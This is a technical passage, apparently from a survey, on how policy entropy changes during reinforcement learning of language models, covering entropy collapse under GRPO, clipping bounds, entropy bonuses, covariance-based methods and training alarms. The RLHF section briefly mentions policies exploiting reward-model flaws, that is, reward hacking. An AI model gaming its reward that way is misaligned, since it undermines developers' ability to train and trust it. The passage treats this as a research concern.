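Take two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and so an entropy of 0.500 nats. Adding 0.1 to the likely token's logit lowers entropy by about 0.022 nats. Adding 0.1 to the rare token's logit raises it by the same amount. (The exact changes are −0.0223 and +0.0220, so the approximation is good for a step of this size.)

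The formula also shows which tokens count as likely. Raising a single logit lowers entropy only if that token's probability exceeds $e^{-H}$. At a position with an entropy of 0.25 nats, the cutoff is 78%, which at most one token can exceed. Raising any other token's logit increases entropy.

### How rewards enter

The basic policy-gradient method moves each logit in the direction that increases expected reward. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantage $A_a$ for token $a$, the change is

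$$\Delta z_a = \eta \sum_b \pi_b\left(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi_a\right)A_b = \eta\,\pi_a\Big(A_a - \sum_b \pi_b A_b\Big) = \eta\,\pi_a A_a.$$

The last step holds because advantages measure performance against the policy's own average, so their mean under the policy is zero. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi_a,\; \pi_a A_a\right).$$

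The natural policy gradient is a variant that adjusts each step for how much it changes the distribution. This adjustment removes the factor $\pi_a$ and leaves the covariance between log-probability and advantage.

In the two-token example, suppose the likely token leads to a correct answer with reward 1 and the rare token to a wrong answer with reward 0. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. The likely token's logit rises by $0.16\eta$, the rare token's logit falls by the same amount, and entropy drops by about $0.071\eta$. If the rare token leads to the correct answer instead, every sign flips and entropy rises by the same amount.

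Whether entropy falls therefore depends on how good the model's guesses already are. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a base model whose probabilities already track the reward will lose entropy even under the simplest policy-gradient method. Cui and colleagues likewise measured higher covariance on easy prompts than on hard ones. A model's entropy is useful as a warning of errors when its likelier answers tend to be right, but that same tendency causes training to lower its entropy.

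Entropy rises instead whenever the covariance is negative. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for agents, shows this by deriving the same identity in continuous time.

### How well the formula predicts real training

The derivation treats every logit as a separate parameter. In a real network the logits share parameters, so an update for one context also changes the probabilities in others. Petrenko and colleagues prove a more general version that weights each pair of tokens by how closely their gradients align. It reduces to a simpler formula like the one above when different tokens' gradients don't interact.

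Cui and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, treating each whole response as a single action. The covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves, starting high and then leveling off, and the covariance stayed positive throughout. When they measured covariance token by token at the first step, the top half of tokens averaged 0.152 but all tokens together averaged 0.003, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The net pressure on entropy is therefore the small difference between two large opposing effects. Xu and colleagues added up estimated entropy changes across tokens and also found that the decreases outweighed the increases, most strongly in the first 50 steps.

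The covariance explains the direction and broad shape of the decline in entropy, but it predicts the change at individual steps poorly. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared the covariance with the measured entropy change at each step of several runs and found generally weak rank correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the reason, because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Hao and colleagues found correlations between −0.00006 and 0.05 for the covariance estimate on three models, which they attribute to its assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their token-level estimate, which also accounts for each position's entropy, reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42.

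If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is unrelated to a token's probability, so the covariance averages zero and entropy should not change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it changes anyway. They attribute this to higher-order terms and mainly to GRPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set fraction. Clipping lowers entropy even though random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so falling entropy does not prove that a model is learning anything correct.

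### Does accuracy cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues proposed that reinforcement learning trades entropy for accuracy at a predictable rate. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of every run and then kept falling toward zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and leveled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

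They fitted accuracy $R$ to policy entropy $H$ with two constants for each combination of model and data:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

At zero entropy this gives $R = b - a$, the ceiling a run approaches as it loses entropy. For small $H$ the curve is nearly a straight line, so a model that starts at 0.25 nats and loses 73% of its entropy should have made 75% of its eventual gain, close to the average they observed.

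Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to just the first 36 steps of runs on the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, and the curve's constants changed smoothly with model size.

However, Cui and colleagues fitted the law to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. In such runs, entropy and accuracy both change quickly and then flatten, so a smooth curve can connect them whether or not one causes the other. They doubt that the law is universal, since other groups saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data that the policy did not generate. Their remedies, which restrict updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance, kept entropy higher and reached higher accuracy than ordinary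 GRPO.

Jin and colleagues tested the trade-off between entropy and accuracy by keeping entropy near its starting level. They measured the starting entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 0.3657 nats on 1,000 training prompts. During training, they strengthened an entropy bonus whenever entropy was below that value and weakened it otherwise. Entropy dipped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems, kept rising and surpassed that of the run without the bonus.

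The controlled run's best checkpoint answered 45.4% of samples correctly, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.0% for the ordinary run and 20.4% for the untrained model. The controlled run ended with an entropy of 0.309 nats, about 17 times the ordinary run's 0.018. Nearly all of the gain in mathematics was therefore possible without the entropy collapse. The controlled run did worse on programming, which neither run trained on, scoring 6.3% on LiveCodeBench compared with the ordinary run's 12.4%.

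Part of the early entropy loss may be harmless. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) examined the fast early stage of training in Qwen2.5-7B and found that entropy fell most in tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important for reasoning became more frequent. Wrong responses also had higher average entropy than right ones during this stage, which is necessary for entropy to be a useful warning signal. Chen and colleagues add that lowering entropy does not guarantee better performance. Entropy falls as models learn in ordinary runs, but learning does not require this loss and cannot be measured by it.

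### Tokens with positive advantage

Jin and colleagues trace the collapse to tokens in responses that score above their group's average. At each position in such a response, the advantage $A$ is positive, so the update raises the sampled token's logit in proportion to $(1-\pi)A$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, and lowers the logit of each alternative $v$ in proportion to $\pi_v A$. Because the sampled token is usually a likely one, a positive advantage tends to make likely tokens even more likely. A negative advantage reverses both changes, which tends to take probability from likely tokens and spread it among the others.

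*STARE* (2026) gives a similar account and stresses that all tokens in a response share one advantage. When GRPO reinforces the step that made a solution work, it therefore also reinforces the routine tokens around it, most of which were already likely.

Frequent sampling of likely tokens does not alone explain the fall in entropy. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, suppose each has an advantage of 1 when drawn. Each draw of the likely token lowers entropy by about $0.089\eta$, and each draw of the rare one raises it by $0.355\eta$, four times as much. The rare token is drawn a quarter as often, so the two effects cancel on average. To first order, entropy declines steadily only if likely tokens have higher advantages than rare ones, or if something such as clipping limits how much the rare tokens' probabilities can rise.

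The experimental evidence is stronger than this argument. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and its entropy ended at 0.015 nats. When they used only tokens with zero or negative advantage, it ended at 0.884. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the values were 0.028 and 2.18. In a similar comparison, Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed rapidly with positive samples alone and stayed high with negative samples alone.

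Entropy can be a poor guide to accuracy. The final entropies of those two Qwen runs differ by a factor of 60, yet their best checkpoints averaged 42.3% and 42.7% on the mathematics benchmarks.

### Repeated updates and narrow data

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers often reuse them. They sample a large batch, split it into smaller ones and update the model on each in turn. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so researchers call the later updates off-policy. Jin and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch and kept the other settings fixed. In the table, accuracy is the best checkpoint's average on the mathematics benchmarks, and entropy is measured in nats at the end of training.

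| Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B entropy | Accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% | 0.136 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% | 0.050 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 0.038 | 21.4% |

More updates per batch raised the reward on the training problems for both Qwen and Llama, but on new problems they hardly helped Qwen and made Llama worse. The extra updates strengthen whichever trend in entropy is already present. When a looser clipping rule made entropy rise, more updates per batch made it rise faster.

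Stale data may not be the main reason for this. Making four updates per batch also quadruples the total number of updates for the same number of batches, and more training alone would lower entropy further. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one, and entropy fell to nearly zero in both cases. Their single-update runs used a learning rate almost three times as high, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stale data either. But those runs do show that entropy can collapse without any off-policy updates.

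Training software often rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit number format, which can add to the fall in entropy. Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding makes the computed ratio between a token's new and old probabilities too large on average. Clipping then stops increases too early and decreases too late, which makes it harder for rare tokens to become more likely. Computing the ratios at full precision removes the bias.

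Narrow training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the full set of about 17,000 problems and on smaller subsets, drawn either at random or from a few clusters of similar problems. Final entropy was 0.118 nats with the full set, but only 0.029 with 616 random problems and 0.024 with 616 clustered ones. The effect of similarity is less certain than that of size. At equal size, the entropies from clustered and random subsets never differed by more than 0.017 nats, and at 5,031 problems the clustered set had the higher entropy. Accuracy again did not track entropy, as the model scored 45.1% after training on the 616 clustered problems and 44.1% after training on the full set.

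### Why a collapsed policy stops learning

When all responses in a GRPO group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no learning signal. The advantage formula itself gives 0/0, which standard implementations set to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, and *BV-Blend* (2026) includes a short proof that the advantages are then exactly zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts.

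How often all responses in a group receive the same reward depends on the model's success rate $p$. With right-or-wrong rewards, the probability is $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for a group of $G$ independent responses. For groups of eight, this is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 43% at 90% and 92% at 99%. It is also 43% at a success rate of 10% and 92% at 1%.

Entropy collapse pushes prompts toward these extremes. Suppose a model has two methods for a problem, one that always works and one that always fails, and uses each half the time. Almost every group of eight sampled answers contains both, and the update favors the working method. If training on other problems has made the model use the failing method 99.9% of the time, the working one appears in only 0.8% of groups, and the rest produce no correction.

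*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated 190 such prompts, all mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered either always correctly or always incorrectly in 512 attempts. During training on these problems, the advantage signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, which mostly held the model near its starting point.

Developers can filter these prompts out, as DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, does. Filtering avoids wasted updates but doesn't supply the missing signal. *COPO* (2025) points out that small models then discard a large portion of their samples, which slows their improvement. Cui and colleagues also filtered prompts, but their runs still reached a plateau, so uniform groups cannot fully explain the plateau.

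A collapsed policy gets only small updates, even from a group with mixed rewards. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that, without entropy control, policy entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is the advantage times $(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. This factor is 0.2 for a token with probability 0.8 and 0.001 for one with probability 0.999. A nearly certain policy rarely samples an alternative, and when it repeats its usual choice, even a strong penalty barely changes it.

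In the training log, a prompt the model has mastered and one it is stuck on can both show low entropy and zero advantages, and only the reward distinguishes them. A deployed model usually has no such reward, so low entropy alone can't distinguish its confident errors from mastery.

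## Entropy bonuses and other ways to hold entropy up

A collapsed policy rarely samples the alternatives it would need to recover, so developers try to keep entropy from falling that far. *What Broke & Why* describes the decline as a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes narrows the policy, and a narrower policy finds fewer new successes to reinforce. The oldest remedy adds entropy to the reward, while newer ones limit the updates that lower entropy most, without changing the reward. Most of these methods raise entropy, but their effect on accuracy varies between models, and some raise it so much that learning stalls.

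### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus changes the training objective to

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] + \alpha H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is policy entropy and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much reward one nat is worth. The idea predates language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that simple policy-gradient methods can settle on nearly deterministic behavior too early, and that a bonus keeps other actions in play long enough for the learner to find better ones. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, the bonus is an optional extra. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which researchers developed from 2008 onward, entropy is part of the goal itself.

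For a single choice among actions, the policy that maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$ gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{r(a)/\alpha}$. The effect of a given $\alpha$ therefore depends on the number of actions. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With two actions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the best policy picks the rewarded action 99.995% of the time. With 150,000 actions, about the size of Qwen2.5's vocabulary, it picks that action only 13% of the time, because the unrewarded actions are so numerous that their combined probability is larger. Halving $\alpha$ to 0.05 raises this to 99.97%.

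A bonus can also favor random tokens over real alternatives. A position with two equally good continuations has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the model instead puts 95% on one token and spreads the other 5% evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, the entropy is 0.79 nats. The second policy gets the larger bonus, although a 400-token response would contain about 20 random tokens. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) concludes that entropy bonuses have a large bias in language-model training. It proposes a "clamped" bonus, which counts only a subset of the tokens at each position.

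A fixed coefficient is hard to choose. Cui and colleagues found that values of 0.0001 and 0.001 barely affected entropy, while 0.01 made it explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than that of their other baselines. A KL penalty toward the starting model also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), the right entropy coefficient also changes with the training data. Petrenko and colleagues object that computing the bonus exactly requires storing a logit for every token in the vocabulary at every position, or 1.2 billion numbers for one response of 8,000 tokens.

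A uniform bonus also encourages variety even where it isn't useful. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls this inefficient because only a small share of positions in a reasoning trace offer anything to explore. *PAEC* (2026) makes a similar criticism but adds that dropping the supposedly unimportant tokens may discard useful gradients.

### Adjusting the coefficient during training

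The Skywork team's answer was to set a target for entropy and let the coefficient adjust itself. As Jin and colleagues write the rule, training applies the bonus at step $k$ only if the measured entropy $H_k$ is below a floor $\delta$:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \kappa & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ c_k - \kappa & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

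Suppose $c$ starts at zero and the step size $\kappa$ is 0.0005. After ten steps below the floor, the coefficient is 0.005. Once entropy rises above the floor, the bonus switches off at once but $c$ falls only gradually, so if entropy dips again soon afterward, the bonus returns at nearly its previous strength. The rule can only push entropy up, so it can't stop entropy from rising for another reason.

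Accuracy still depends on where the floor is set. Jin and colleagues' controlled run, described earlier, used this rule with the floor at the model's starting entropy and slightly beat ordinary GRPO in mathematics. With a floor of 0.2 nats, the rule held entropy at 0.197, but accuracy was 43.1%, about two points below both that run and ordinary GRPO.

### How each clipping bound moves entropy

Clipping limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled the response. PPO and GRPO maximize

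$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\right),$$

usually with both $\varepsilon$ values at 0.2. If the advantage $A$ is positive, the gradient vanishes once $\rho$ exceeds 1.2. If it is negative, the gradient vanishes once $\rho$ falls below 0.8.

The upper bound mainly restrains rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the bound at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it because the bound would be 108%. DAPO's Clip-Higher raises $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28 and leaves $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ unchanged. If a useful token rose to the bound in every batch, it would need 22 batches to go from 1% to 50% under the default and 16 under Clip-Higher.

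The lower bound has the opposite effect, because it stops training from cutting the probability of rare tokens further. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that both effects hold, to first order and with high probability, for policies that put most of their probability on one token. Pretrained language models fit this description well. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had at least 90% of the probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. A network with random weights has no such dominant tokens, and its entropy stayed roughly constant when it was trained with random rewards.

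Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping in a real network by copying a training run of Qwen2.5-3B after one update and changing only the clipping in the next one. Clipping at the lower bound raised entropy by about 0.0006 nats, and clipping at the upper bound lowered it by about 0.0015. With equal bounds, the upper one therefore has the larger effect, which explains why entropy falls even when rewards are random. The test used the AdamW optimizer, so the directions of these effects do not depend on the proof's simplified updates.

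The names are confusing. "Clip-high" in Park and colleagues' title is the event in which the upper bound stops an update, which lowers entropy. "Clip-Higher" raises that bound, so these events become rarer and entropy rises. Jin and colleagues use "Clip-Lower" for a *larger* $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$, which moves the lower bound down and lets training suppress rare tokens further. They tested the effect of each setting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with accuracy averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

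| Setting | Ratios allowed before clipping | Final entropy (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.80 to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Clip-Lower | 0.72 to 1.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88 to 1.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | any | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Clip-Higher multiplied the final entropy by 30 without improving accuracy. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy was almost the same without the upper bound (38.2%) as with it (38.0%), but removing the bound raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. Higher entropy made the model's attempts more varied, but a user who takes only one answer would see little difference in accuracy.

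### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues target individual tokens. Since entropy falls when log-probability and advantage vary together, they score every token $i$ in a batch by its contribution to that covariance:

$$C_i = \left(\log\pi(y_i) - \overline{\log\pi}\right)\left(A_i - \overline{A}\right),$$

where the bars denote averages over the batch. A few tokens have extreme scores. At the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

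Clip-Cov randomly selects tokens with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch (400 tokens in a batch of two million), and removes them from the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores (the top 0.2% for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model) and penalizes the policy for moving away from the probabilities it gave them when it generated them. Developers can tune how high entropy stays by changing the share of tokens that Clip-Cov removes or the size of KL-Cov's penalty.

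At low entropy, Clip-Cov mostly protects rare tokens in wrong responses from punishment, much as a tighter lower clipping bound would, rather than restraining likely tokens in correct responses. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.25 and the average advantage is zero. In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, a nearly certain token in a correct response scores at most 0.25 × 1.73, or 0.43, which is too low for Clip-Cov to select. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong response scores (−4.36) × (−0.58), or about 2.5.

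### Positive-Advantage Reweighting

Jin and colleagues traced the collapse to tokens with positive advantage, and their own method multiplies the loss on those tokens by a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Two versions raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on a fixed schedule. A third adjusts it according to entropy:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \begin{cases} \max(\lambda_k - 0.05,\; 0) & \text{if } H_k < \delta \\ \min(\lambda_k + 0.05,\; 1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

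When entropy is too low, training gives more weight to penalizing wrong responses, which spreads probability out. When entropy is too high, training gives more weight to reinforcing correct responses. Unlike the adaptive bonus, this rule can either raise or lower entropy, and it never rewards randomness directly. With $\delta = 0.2$, entropy ended at 0.187 nats and average accuracy at 45.7%, the highest in the study.

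The careful weighting may not matter much, however. When the researchers dropped a small random subset of positive-advantage tokens, accuracy was 44.9%. All these models were trained only on mathematics. The one trained with entropy-guided weights scored 6.9% on the LiveCodeBench programming test, compared with 12.4% for the one trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Do these methods improve accuracy?

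Cui and colleagues reported the largest gains, on Qwen2.5-32B. GRPO averaged 45.8% over seven mathematics benchmarks, Clip-Higher 47.2%, Clip-Cov 50.3% and KL-Cov 52.2%. (Plain means of the seven printed scores differ from these by up to 0.7 points but rank the methods in the same order.) KL-Cov beat GRPO by about 15 points on each of two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025. verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation of a widely used training library, includes scripts for running KL-Cov at both model sizes.

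Other researchers' comparisons on smaller models are less favorable. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, tested several of the same methods on two models. The table gives average accuracy in percent, which for Chen and colleagues is the plain mean of their six mathematics scores. The studies used different benchmarks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

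| Method | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| Entropy bonus | – | – | 46.5 | 50.4 | 45.4 (adaptive) |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 53.6 | 44.0 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 45.0 |
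| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | – | – | 43.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, Clip-Cov beat GRPO by 1.8 points in one study and trailed it by 0.7 in the other. Chance could explain many of these gaps. Park and colleagues ran each of their settings three times, and the standard deviation of average accuracy ranged from 1.0 to 3.1 points. The gains on the 32B model are larger than that, but the methods' own developers reported them, and both independent comparisons in the table used 7B models.

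Chen and colleagues' own method varies the clipping bounds with each token's probability and the stage of training. A schedule that raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second averaged 56.1% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, well above every method in the table. On Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 47.4%, slightly below Clip-Higher. Nobody has yet found an entropy level that works best in general, and Cui and colleagues saw no relation between the level they set and accuracy.

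### Entropy explosion

Entropy can also rise too far. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO, including Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it stayed high and volatile while accuracy stopped improving. The extra entropy was not productive exploration. Early in training, the high-entropy tokens included varied words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80 they were mostly formulaic ones such as "so" and "let". The plateau remained at other values of $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ between 0.20 and 0.28.

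Wu and colleagues found that responses with negative advantage accounted for most of the rise in entropy. Penalizing a token moves its probability to all the others, including tokens that are just as bad. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) provides evidence that such increases do harm. In runs on two models and two datasets, entropy rose sharply at the onset of reward collapse, in which the reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down. Suppressing the tokens that a first-order formula predicted would raise entropy most made training more stable, while suppressing those predicted to lower it most brought the collapse on sooner.

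Quantile Advantage Estimation changes the baseline against which GRPO compares each response. GRPO uses the group's mean reward. The new method uses a quantile $K$, by default 0.4, and for right-or-wrong rewards this reduces to a switch based on the group's success rate $p$:

$$b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K. \end{cases}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the baseline is 0. The correct responses have an advantage of 2.31 and the wrong ones have zero instead of −0.58, so training no longer penalizes the many wrong answers to a hard problem. If seven of eight are correct, the baseline is 1. The correct responses have zero advantage and the wrong one has −3.02, so training stops reinforcing answers that the model already gives reliably. About 80% of responses have no influence on the update.

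Adding this baseline to Clip-Higher raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 39.7% to 48.2%. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts hardly changed, at 71.2% and 71.6%, so the gain came from greater reliability on problems the model could already solve sometimes. Adding the baseline to KL-Cov made almost no difference to single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024. Developers still have to choose $K$, and Wu and colleagues recommend 0.4 when the baseline policy's entropy is high and 0.6 when it is low.

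### Entropy control in RLHF

All the experiments above used checkable answers. In RLHF, the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, but a learned reward model adds a risk, since a policy can narrow onto responses that exploit the model's flaws. Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, strengthens the KL penalty when entropy is low. The penalty applies only when $D$, a smoothed estimate of the divergence from the reference model, exceeds a moving threshold $\tau$:

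$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \lambda\,(D-\tau)^2 \cdot \max\!\left(0.5,\; \frac{H_{\text{floor}}}{H(\pi)+0.1}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed scale and $H_{\text{floor}}$ is 2.0 nats. The last factor is 0.95 at an entropy of 2.0 nats, 1.8 at 1.0 and 5.7 at 0.25. The penalty for the same drift from the reference model is therefore six times as large when the policy is nearly deterministic, at 0.25 nats, as it is at 2.0.

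Over 2,000 training steps, SAFE's average reward was 0.725, compared with 0.689 for PPO. PPO had two sudden drops in reward of more than 20%, and SAFE had none. By the last 50 steps their rewards were almost equal, at 0.729 and 0.726.

The evidence for SAFE is weak. It comes from one three-billion-parameter model, one dataset and one reward model. The paper calculates its tiny p-values as if successive training steps were independent observations, which they are not, and it gives two different figures for SAFE's average KL estimate, 0.173 and −0.053. SAFE also combines the entropy factor with a second value network, an adaptive threshold and an ordinary entropy bonus, and no experiment separates their effects. The value networks, which predict reward, had 435 sudden jumps in error, compared with 28 under PPO. Maity hypothesizes that SAFE resists reward hacking but did not test this.

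### What higher entropy is worth for safety

If a policy still samples alternatives, later training can correct a bad habit by penalizing it. Higher entropy may also preserve some of the difference between right and wrong answers that a deployed warning system depends on. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which speeds up entropy collapse, narrowed the gap further, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 preserved more of it, with 0.002 preserving the most. The finding covers one model trained on mathematics, and comparing average log-probabilities does not test how well a threshold would catch errors.

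To make entropy a better warning sign, training has to raise it more on wrong answers than on correct ones, and none of these methods is designed to do that. If an entropy bonus raised the entropy of every answer by the same amount, the ranking of answers and the AUROC would stay the same, but more of the correct answers would cross a fixed threshold and trigger needless checks.

Holding entropy at a target also makes it less informative about the training run. In Jin and colleagues' study, four of the methods ended with entropies between 0.187 and 0.209 nats, but accuracy ranged from 43.1% to 45.7%. When a controller keeps entropy at 0.2, a reading of 0.2 mostly shows that the controller works. A problem that would have lowered entropy instead raises the bonus coefficient $c$ or lowers the weight $\lambda$, so developers need to log those values too. Even then, the controller regulates only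 average entropy, so the policy can collapse on some prompts while it grows noisier on others.

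## Reading entropy as an alarm during training

When no controller holds policy entropy at a target, falling entropy means the model's sampled responses are becoming more predictable. This happens both while a model is learning and after it has stopped learning, so an engineer needs a second measurement, such as the reward, to decide whether to end the run.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes both cases in one project, which trained a small model to answer questions by searching a document collection. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps, the responses to each question became more alike, and learning stalled. Nothing crashed, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can look flat but acceptable. In the fifth version, entropy fell from about 0.73 to 0.64, and between steps 500 and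 750 accuracy rose by 8.4 points on one question set and 5.6 on another. These gains are weak evidence that the decline was healthy, because each set had only about 36 questions, so the model answered just three more correctly on the first set and two more on the second.

An alarm level from one project may be useless in another. The fifth version's lowest entropy was more than three times the first version's starting entropy. In a separate group of Verma's runs, which used a different kind of network, the highest entropy each method sustained ranged from 2.68 to 3.84 nats. Verma therefore compares entropy only among runs on the same task.

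### Falling entropy with a stalled reward

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, built an alarm for an agent that answers questions about images by searching the web, with up to 75 rounds of tool use per question. Generating the responses for one training step took about 25 minutes for most of the run, so continuing after learning had stopped was expensive. Their rule calls a collapse when two conditions hold together:

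$$H(u) \le H(u-w) - d \quad\text{and}\quad |S(u) - S(u-w)| \le m.$$

Here $H(u)$ is token entropy at update $u$ and $S(u)$ is the score that a judging model gives the final answers, both averaged over the last $w$ updates. An alarm requires several checks in a row in which entropy has dropped by at least $d$ while the score has moved by no more than $m$. For example, if $d$ is 0.05 nats and $m$ is 0.01, a fall in entropy from 0.30 to 0.22 counts toward an alarm if the score went from 0.410 to 0.415, but not if it rose to 0.46.

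When the alarm triggers, the training program restores the model and optimizer from the last checkpoint before the collapse. It then resumes training with a stronger entropy bonus (a coefficient of 0.005) and a learning rate reduced from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. In the main run, training resumed from step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, and the validation score at step 25 was higher than it had been at that step before the restart.

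This single rescue changed both the bonus and the learning rate, so the recovery can't be credited to entropy alone. A looser limit on tool use during testing may also have helped. The final validation score was 42.3% with a limit of 75 rounds, while Tai and colleagues report 35.7% on the same benchmark with a limit of 50.

The rule can also miss failures and raise false alarms. Its second condition uses the absolute change in the score, so a quickly falling score doesn't count as a plateau and doesn't trigger the rule. Detecting this would require a separate check. A false alarm can occur when a model has mastered its training problems, because the score stays flat near its maximum while entropy keeps falling.

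Behavior may give an earlier warning than the reward. In four of Verma's failed runs, the number of search rounds per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when that number exceeds 1.5 times its usual value, but describes the multiplier as a rule of thumb fitted to those runs.

### Checking entropy before reinforcement learning starts

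A model's output distribution may already be too narrow when reinforcement learning begins. Aphale and Liu (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, in their ICML 2026 workshop paper *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned the model on 5,000 problems, saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps, using three random seeds.

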